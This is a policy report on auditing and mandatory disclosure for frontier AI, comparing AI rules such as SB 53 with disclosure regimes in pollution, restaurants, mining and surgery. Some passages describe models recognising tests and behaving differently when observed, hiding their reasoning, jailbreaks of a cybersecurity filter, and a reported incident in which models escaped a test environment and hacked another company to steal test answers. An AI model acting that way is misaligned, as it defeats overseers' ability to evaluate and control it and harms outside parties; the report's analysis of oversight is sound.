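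Complaints were likely to be rare, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Complaints about frontier AI are likely to be rare too, because members of the public can't tell whether a developer skipped a safety test. California's SB 53 avoids the problem of null compliance for the largest developers, because its revenue threshold makes it fairly clear which companies it covers. But the problem would return if an audit duty depended on the company's own view of whether its model was dangerous.

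### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to auditing a whole company. Every very large platform and search engine must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. The auditor can demand data, visit premises and question staff.

The first large batch of audit reports appeared in late 2024. Big accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's host used a smaller specialist, Holistic AI.

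For each duty, an auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. A single negative opinion makes the overall verdict negative. Although the companies paid the auditors, the auditors found failures at most of the large platforms. But they gave no opinion on some of the most disputed duties because the European Commission was investigating the same subject.

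A platform has a month to say what it will change in response or explain why it won't. In the first round, platforms promised to fix many of the faults and disputed others. These replies are the companies' own accounts, so they are weak evidence of what changed. The audits also did not prompt the case that led to X's fine, since the Commission had opened its investigation about a year before the first audit reports appeared.

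The auditors had the most difficulty where the law was vague. They could easily check whether a platform had published a report on time. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, without specifying how much a platform must reduce, for example, harm to teenagers. The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance, and an auditor with nothing better may end up relying on them.

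### Why is there no pass mark for severe risks?

AI auditors face a worse version of the same difficulty. Gujarat's auditors could check their readings against numerical limits, but no comparable limit exists for how much help a model may give someone building a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

One reason is that nobody can run an experiment to measure how many more attacks a model would cause. Researchers can test whether novices with a model answer laboratory questions better than novices with a search engine. Suppose those with the model score 45% and those with the search engine score 30%. To set a pass mark, someone has to estimate how many more attacks that improvement would cause, with very few past attacks to learn from. Someone must then decide how much extra risk is acceptable in return for the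 model's benefits, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

Without a public standard, auditors fall back on the company's safety framework, which may be unfinished when they are hired. Under the White House timetable, the six companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their technical safety controls.

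This objection is weaker against audits of claims and practices. An auditor can establish whether biologists had two weeks or three days without knowing how much risk society should accept. For now, such audits may be more dependable than a verdict that a model is "safe".

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, perhaps because the questions look artificial or resemble something in their training data. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass an honest audit and then behave differently for customers.

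According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's abilities and risks, described more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. These changes remove one of the easiest ways to notice that a model has recognised a test.

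In a related experiment that Krywko describes, the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The average effect was small, but models that identified the user as an AI company's employee tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. The experiment shows that an auditor and a customer can get different answers from the same model, though it doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors.

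Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's work when there is no sign that anyone is watching, much like driving the Volkswagen on an ordinary road. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. This is a serious limit for rare disasters, because an auditor could read a million ordinary conversations without finding one in which a user seriously tried to build a weapon, and can't put off testing until someone does. So auditors will probably need both artificial tests and real samples. Access to a model's internals may help explain any difference between the two, though the methods for reading internals are still unreliable.

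### Should auditors earn more for catching violations?

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to argue that paying auditors for each violation they find could destroy the market for good audits. A government might try such payments because auditors who depend on their clients tend to be lenient.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests. Good tests cost more than AI companies will pay, so a good auditor loses money without government support, while a poor one breaks even and detects nothing. The companies see how good their auditor is and then decide how careful to be. Some companies would be safe or unsafe whatever the auditor did. The difficulty is with companies that are careful only if their auditor is good.

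Suppose good tests cost an auditor an extra $1 million per client, and the government pays $3 million for each violation the auditor catches. A company that expects a good auditor will follow the rules, so the auditor finds nothing and loses $1 million. A poor auditor also finds nothing but avoids that loss. Because the government pays auditors only for catching violations, not for preventing them, they stop investing in good tests and companies go back to taking risks. Bova calls this an "Adversarial Incentive".

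The alternative, a "Vigilant Incentive", pays each auditor unless the government finds evidence that the auditor missed a violation it should have caught. The good auditor now receives $3 million and keeps $2 million after costs. In a simplified version of the model, the poor auditor's expected payment is $3 million × (1 − q), where q is the chance that the government discovers what the auditor missed. Good tests are therefore more profitable only if q is more than one in three.

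That condition may be hard to meet. Ordinary scrutiny probably catches fewer than one accounting fraud in three, and a missed danger in an AI model might stay hidden until a disaster. If the government raised the payment to $10 million, q would need to be only one in ten. But it would then be paying large sums to many auditors who had found nothing, and taxpayers might reasonably question the spending. Bova accepts that the scheme needs a government that can monitor the AI market well.

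In Bova's model, strong auditing can slow companies down even when the risks are low and the delay does more harm than good. The main version has 50 AI companies, but incentives for auditors do less to improve safety when there are about ten, which is closer to the number at the real frontier.

The warning about rewards for catching violations also depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is. If a regulator assigned auditors at random and kept their methods secret, some careless companies would be caught, and good auditors would have violations to find. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy suggests another solution, because an accurate report of a clean factory earned as much as an accurate report of a dirty one. A government could pay a similar bonus for AI tests that a second team can repeat. This would be much harder for a judgment such as METR's on rogue deployments, because no second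 measurement can show whether it is right.

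## Has compulsory disclosure changed conduct in other industries?

An audit report or safety framework has an effect only when someone with power over the company reads it and responds. Lawmakers have relied on such responses for decades, requiring labels on food, figures in company accounts and letter grades in restaurant windows. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these policies.

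### How is publishing information supposed to work?

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies and describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes information that it would rather keep to itself.
2. Someone whose choices matter to the company reads and understands it.
3. The reader acts on it, for example by buying elsewhere, selling shares or complaining to an official.
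4. The company notices and changes its conduct.

A company that expects a bad reaction may also change its conduct before anyone reads what it discloses. But disclosure doesn't achieve its purpose if people react in the wrong way. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read the new labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which doesn't reduce heart disease.

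People use disclosed information when they understand it and receive it while making a decision. A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door meets both conditions. American employers must provide data sheets on dangerous chemicals, but in one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets said, and few workers could easily change jobs or persuade their managers to buy different chemicals. Large American employers must also announce mass layoffs 60 days ahead, but by then they have already made the decision.

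Disclosure can work even when customers rarely read it. American banks must publish data on whom they lend to. People looking for a mortgage hardly ever consult it, but community groups and regulators do, especially when a bank that wants to merge has to show that it has served poorer neighbourhoods. Fung and colleagues rate this policy as highly effective.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the cycle usually breaks down. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three states, and they argue that disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers, companies and readers all do a long series of unlikely things. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that this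 ignores many cases where disclosure does seem to work.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly write about standard forms given to someone facing a difficult and unfamiliar choice, such as taking out a mortgage or having prostate surgery. Such a form fails if that person doesn't understand it, whereas a report on a factory or an AI model could work if a single journalist, fund manager or official understands it.

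If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of working, the whole cycle works 24% of the time with one reader (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If ten people read the report independently and one successful reader is enough, the chance rises to 69%. More readers cannot raise it above 70%, because they all depend on the company having published something true and relevant.

### Toxic pollution that companies measured themselves

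The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is probably the best-known American disclosure law. It requires factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year, but not to reduce those releases. The government publishes the figures.

The economist James Hamilton found that investors reacted immediately to the first figures, published in 1989, and that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Senior executives also had to sign the reports, and some said that this made them look at their company's total toxic pollution for the first time, according to Fung and colleagues.

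Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to know how much of this the inventory caused, because nobody had collected comparable figures before it began, and Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990. Actual releases may also have fallen less than reported ones. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and research that Fung and colleagues cite suggests that some cut their reported totals by changing their estimation methods or definitions.

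In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' figures with readings from government air monitors. The large drops in emissions that companies reported did not always match the monitor readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also looked suspicious because their digits did not follow the pattern that such measurements normally produce. Numbers from Gujarat's factory auditors also showed signs of being made up.

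Measuring releases in pounds caused a separate problem. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, but journalists ranked factories by total pounds and called those at the top the "worst" polluters. This gave companies a reason to cut their largest releases by weight. A factory could improve its ranking by releasing 10,000 fewer pounds of a mild solvent, while a rival that eliminated ten pounds of a potent carcinogen would barely change its own.

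### Did restaurant grades make food safer?

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. The county government responded within weeks, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Inspections were not new, but diners had rarely seen the results before.

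Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection results and confidential tax records to follow 13,544 restaurants. Before the hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses. Admissions fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. This became one of the most influential results in the study of disclosure, and Fung and colleagues relied on it when they rated the grades as highly effective. After the result was published, nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades. Later researchers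 found that people had cited it in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

Those researchers were Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019). They had accepted the 20% figure and were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle when they noticed that such illnesses fluctuate too much for a trial to detect even an effect of that size. So they returned to the Los Angeles data and extended it from five years to 26.

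The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before grading began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when restaurants posted the first grade cards. Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect. Between 1995 and 1999, admissions fell by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California.

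Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that there was no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California, but suggest that the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect and found no significant evidence of it. The original study had also assumed that grades in one city did not affect restaurants in the next. The outbreak seems a more likely explanation than the grades, though the data can't completely rule out the grades.

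Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good reason to think that diners noticed the grades and restaurants wanted better ones. A more recent study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, found that when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with others.

Without the health result, generous inspectors are again a concern. The Transparency Policy Project, the research group that Fung, Graham and Weil founded, notes evidence of growing leniency in Los Angeles, grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Diners clearly preferred restaurants with an A, but nobody has shown convincingly that the grades prevented illness.

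### Old information in a new place

Mining offers a cleaner test because the American mine safety regulator had long published its records of violations and injuries online. In 2010 Congress required publicly traded companies to repeat these records in their financial reports. In 2017 Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

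After a law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, inspectors' citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies had slowed some work down to make it safer. The records were already public, but few investors would have searched a safety regulator's website for them, and managers knew that shareholders would see the financial report. The comparison is imperfect because an explosion had killed 29 miners at a mine of the listed company Massey Energy a few months before the law passed, and that alone may have made other listed companies more careful.

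### One press release, 210 inspections

The largest measured effect came from a regulator's press releases. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a threshold ($40,000 in most regions). It sent these to local newspapers and trade magazines. For example, when it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, the local paper reported the violations the same day.

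OSHA issued press releases for penalties above a cutoff, which created something close to an experiment. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the second got a press release. OSHA hadn't told employers about the cutoff, so they couldn't try to stay below it. In a draft of the study, Johnson (2017) compared other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of each violator. Those near a publicised violator later had 73% fewer violations, and fewer serious accidents, than those near a violator just below the cutoff.

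*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), the published version, estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A press release takes far less work, which matters for an agency that can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year.

Johnson found the improvement only in places where unions were strong. This suggests that employers mainly feared their own workers, who could use the story to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and were reacting less to the news that OSHA was active. Polluters, by contrast, did react to such news when a regulator fined a nearby plant. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, press releases may have less effect as unions and local newspapers decline.

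This gives some hope for small fines under laws such as SB 53, since the publicity from a $1 million penalty might hurt a large AI developer more than the expense. But the comparison is limited, because OSHA's press releases drew attention to employers the press usually ignored and were read by workers who were in danger themselves, while journalists already follow every frontier developer.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

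Around 1990 New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and later by surgeon, and Pennsylvania followed. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital with difficult cases would not look worse than it was. New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

Surgical death rates can fall because surgeons operate better or because they decline to operate on patients who are likely to die. Adjusting the rates for patients' risk was supposed to remove the incentive to turn these patients away, but surgeons can see signs of frailty that no formula includes. In a mid-1990s survey of Pennsylvania's heart specialists, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on very ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

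A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on heart surgery, with those in other states. It included patients who didn't have surgery, so that surgeons' choice of whom to operate on wouldn't distort the results. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest people. These results cover only the first few years, and hospitals may have made better use of the data later.

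In another Pennsylvania survey, only 12% of bypass patients had known about the state's guide before their operation. So the hospitals reacted strongly to a guide that hardly any of their patients read, perhaps because they expected newspapers, insurers or colleagues to read it.

### What tobacco and oil companies kept to themselves

In all of these cases, the law required disclosure or officials collected the facts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, looks instead at what happens when companies can keep their own research private. It uses the history of tobacco and oil to argue that AI developers should have to disclose more.

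Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and supported research bodies that would call for more studies. When Congress required a warning label on cigarette packets in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous", and fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state action. This illustrates Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that disclosure can displace better regulation.

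In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American association, received a report linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. A later study that Bommasani and colleagues cite judged 63% to 83% of ExxonMobil's global warming projections accurate, though the company had publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer warned the Institute's private task force that climate change could stop the world economy from growing. Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use.

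In both the tobacco and oil industries, outside scientists had published much of the evidence of harm, but the public didn't know that the companies' own scientists agreed with it. A duty to publish internal research would have made it much harder for the companies to spread doubt, but it might not have made people stop smoking or burning oil.

AI companies could hide more than tobacco companies did, because nobody outside can study an unreleased model without their permission. In that respect, the argument for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco. But a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test its models, so the duty has to cover which tests it runs as well as what they show.

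Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They conclude that transparency isn't enough by itself, because a company can distort evidence that is already public. They want outsiders to verify what companies report.

### Which conditions do AI companies' readers meet?

Experience in other industries suggests that disclosure changes conduct only when companies report comparable figures, someone independent checks them, and readers can switch companies, sue or impose a sanction.

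| | What readers can compare | Who checks it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical, a poor guide to danger | Usually nobody; companies may estimate | Investors, campaigners, regulators |
| Restaurant grades | One letter | County inspectors | Diners, at the door |
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Federal inspectors, for the citations | Investors |
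| Workplace press releases | Violations and penalties | Federal inspectors | Workers, where unions are strong |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rates | State officials, from hospital records | Patients, few of whom knew of them |

Disclosure of heart surgery results had a comparable measure and official oversight, and still went badly. Hospitals could improve their scores without improving the surgery. An AI developer could likewise improve its test results without making its model safer, by choosing which dangerous abilities to test for or by training the model on questions like those in the test.

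Frontier AI does not yet have a comparable measure. Developers set their own danger thresholds, so readers can't compare two safety frameworks as they could two restaurant grades. Independent checks are still mostly voluntary.

Customers of AI companies can switch quite easily, since several developers sell similar models. But switching protects them only from harms they would suffer as customers. A diner can avoid a dirty restaurant's food by eating elsewhere, but someone who cancels a subscription because a model has weak safeguards against biological weapons still faces the same danger. Bommasani and colleagues write that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

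Investors in listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta can sell their shares, and the mining study suggests that they would notice a simple safety record in the financial reports. SB 53 does not require such a record. Even if it did, investors would care mainly about risks to profit. As with pollution, harm to outsiders may threaten profit very little.

Regulators are best placed to act on disclosures, because they can demand information that the public never sees and punish a company for lying. But the state laws let them do little about a risk that a company reports honestly. If a developer discloses a serious danger and has followed its own framework, the Attorney General has no breach to sue over. The regulators who used the mortgage data had more influence, because banks needed their approval to merge. The EU's AI Office can also do more than the states, since it can act on a risk even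 if the company concealed nothing.

Johnson's results suggest that employees may matter as much as any of these groups. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so they have some of the bargaining power that unions gave factory workers. They also understand safety documents better than most customers or investors do. But they often know a report's contents before the company publishes it, so they learn less from disclosure than outsiders do. Many also own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

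## What have AI companies disclosed, and what have they left out?

Even a well-placed reader can do little with a report that omits the important facts. SB 53 gives companies a lot of freedom over what they include, which its supporters defend as "trust but verify".

### The case for "trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the approach in their 2025 report for California's governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends it as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to a serious accident if they wait for firm evidence.

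AI companies have much of the technical knowledge that lawmakers lack, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions. It also requires them to publish their reasoning and lets government bodies check it. The state learns which risks are real and which precautions work, and can write stricter rules later with better evidence.

A detailed rule could quickly go out of date. For example, a law that prescribed the hacking tests OpenAI used in April 2025 would have been obsolete within months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company introduced a test of complete cyberattacks that April, replaced some of its hacking puzzles in July because they had become trivial, and had added to the cyberattack test three times by February 2026.

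Supporters don't expect companies' word to be enough. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, say that SB 53 should not be the last step and that California needs to be better able to evaluate models.

The Carnegie study is not an independent endorsement of the earlier report. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the report and co-wrote the study, has since joined Anthropic. But outsiders can test their argument. If it is right, companies will publish things that lawmakers didn't already know, in a form that somebody can check.

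### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what AI companies publish since 2023. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses. The indicators cover what went into the company's main model, such as the sources of the training data, the model itself, including tests for dangerous abilities, and what happens after release, such as how people use it.

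| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies could use their submissions to publish facts they had not released before, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. No law required this, so companies had probably not published some of these facts earlier because nobody had asked for them.

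The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Stricter scoring can't explain everything, because companies' scores changed very differently. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, while IBM and the business software company Writer gained. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

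Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The 13 companies covered by Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* share little or nothing about their environmental or social impact, according to the article. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design.

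AI companies publish much more about safety tests, but usually not enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much a good score means.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish almost everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information, and it probably has fewer secrets that the leading developers would want.

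The 2025 edition appeared a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it can only serve as a baseline. The law also wouldn't fill most of the gaps, because it concerns catastrophic risk and doesn't require companies to disclose their training data or energy use.

### What changed when publication became compulsory?

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was among the company's first under SB 53. OpenAI had published similar reports throughout 2025, so publication alone is weak evidence of the law's effect.

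The report does contain some unflattering facts. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter OpenAI used to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that got past the filter on every example the testers were given. The UK AI Security Institute found another jailbreak in about ten hours.

OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report that persuaded its safety advisers to accept the safeguards. It said the full version contained details useful to attackers. That concern is reasonable, but without the full report outsiders cannot check the most important decision, which was to accept the safeguards.

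*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the AI Office. Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that had not, mostly because they published more on topics such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code changed anything, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

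Training data is a better test because companies had published little about it before. A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

OpenAI and xAI have both published summaries of their training data under AB 2013, but the public has learned little from them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes both summaries as broad. OpenAI's covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. An illustrator can't find out from it whether OpenAI trained a model on a particular drawing, though AB 2013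 doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

Companies have a financial reason to keep the summaries vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that the likely penalty for ignoring AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation, while a detailed summary could expose a developer to much more expensive copyright or privacy claims. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations of AB 2013.

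### Did OpenAI break its own promise?

The GPT-5.3-Codex report also led to the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical", and promises safeguards for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, meaning it might remove the obstacles that keep hackers from attacking on a large scale.

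OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. The model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests, but OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Since the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, it applied the High rating as a precaution.

The rating triggered two kinds of safeguard. The first protects against customers misusing the model, and OpenAI described many such measures. The second protects against the model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research when the company uses it heavily for its own work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

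In its report, OpenAI described a system that reviewed the model's internal activity after the fact. The company acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to count as adequate protection, but argued that its framework had never required the full safeguards for this model.

In a note in the same report, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

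Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release and couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. An earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI was inconsistent in how it handled uncertainty about the model's abilities. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that ability out. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability, even though it admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. If OpenAI had also assumed autonomy unless it could rule it out, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of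 the framework.

The report also contained some contrary evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the model and observed it making new findings on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. This doesn't prove that the model could operate alone inside a company, but it makes the lack of a good autonomy test more important.

In February, California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release had become public by early December 2026, so no court has ruled on which reading was right.

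The disagreement returned in July, when OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from an internal test environment. The models broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking, and reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked in an interview where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). These were newer models, so their behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February.

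Several experts thought the July models had even reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for argument, because one route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models had met the definition, but it promised to publish the results of a review.

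California's SB 53 did not help with this incident either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the law's reporting and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety rules.

### Can a state enforce a promise that the company wrote?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on published documents. A small watchdog compared OpenAI's promises with its report and raised the alarm within days of the release. In terms of the disclosure cycle, readers found the information, understood it and acted on it. But they had no power over the company, and the one official who did took no visible action.

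The Attorney General would have faced two problems in court. The first is that OpenAI wrote the rule and could explain afterwards what it had meant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had warned two months earlier that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. They could treat safety frameworks the same way, but no court has yet decided whether to.

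The second problem is that OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence. Even if a judge settled the meaning of "long-range autonomy", the state would still have to show that the model had it, and OpenAI said that no test for it existed. A promise about conduct, such as two weeks of outside testing, is much easier to enforce than one that applies only once a model reaches a certain ability.

OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing its framework before the release. Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish such a change, a developer could apparently weaken its framework, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later. Johnston told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies only to choose a plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it until they change it.

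Supporters of flexible promises can reply that strict enforcement would make companies less candid. The critics' case relied heavily on OpenAI's own admissions that its wording was unclear, its monitoring inadequate and its tests of autonomy weak. If California had fined OpenAI based on those admissions, lawyers at every other developer would have had a reason to delete similar ones from the next report. Lawmakers would then have lost some of the evidence that "trust but verify" is supposed to give them. They now know, for instance, that a leading developer can't reliably measure an ability its safeguards depend on.

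This is a good reason to let companies revise their promises, but not to let them decide what an old promise meant. A state could allow a developer to change any commitment for its next model while holding it to the text that was public when it released the last one. The company could still admit that a rule had turned out badly, but it would have to do so before the rule became inconvenient.

Such a law might still encourage vague frameworks. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring every framework to state a few things exactly, such as how long outside testers will have and who can approve an exception. But they would then be writing some of the rules themselves, and a few of those rules would age badly.

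### xAI's challenge to compulsory disclosure

Elon Musk's company xAI argues that a state can't force it to publish even a summary of its training data. It sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

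xAI says its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. If a developer found that an obscure archive made its model much better at chemistry, for example, naming the archive would tell every rival where to look. xAI argues that forcing it to reveal such secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow.

California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The summaries companies have published so far support the state on this point, since competitors could copy hardly anything from them, but the public learns hardly anything from them either. If California required enough detail to make the summaries useful, the trade-secret objection would become stronger.

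xAI's other main argument could affect many more laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
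|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it | Laws rarely survive |
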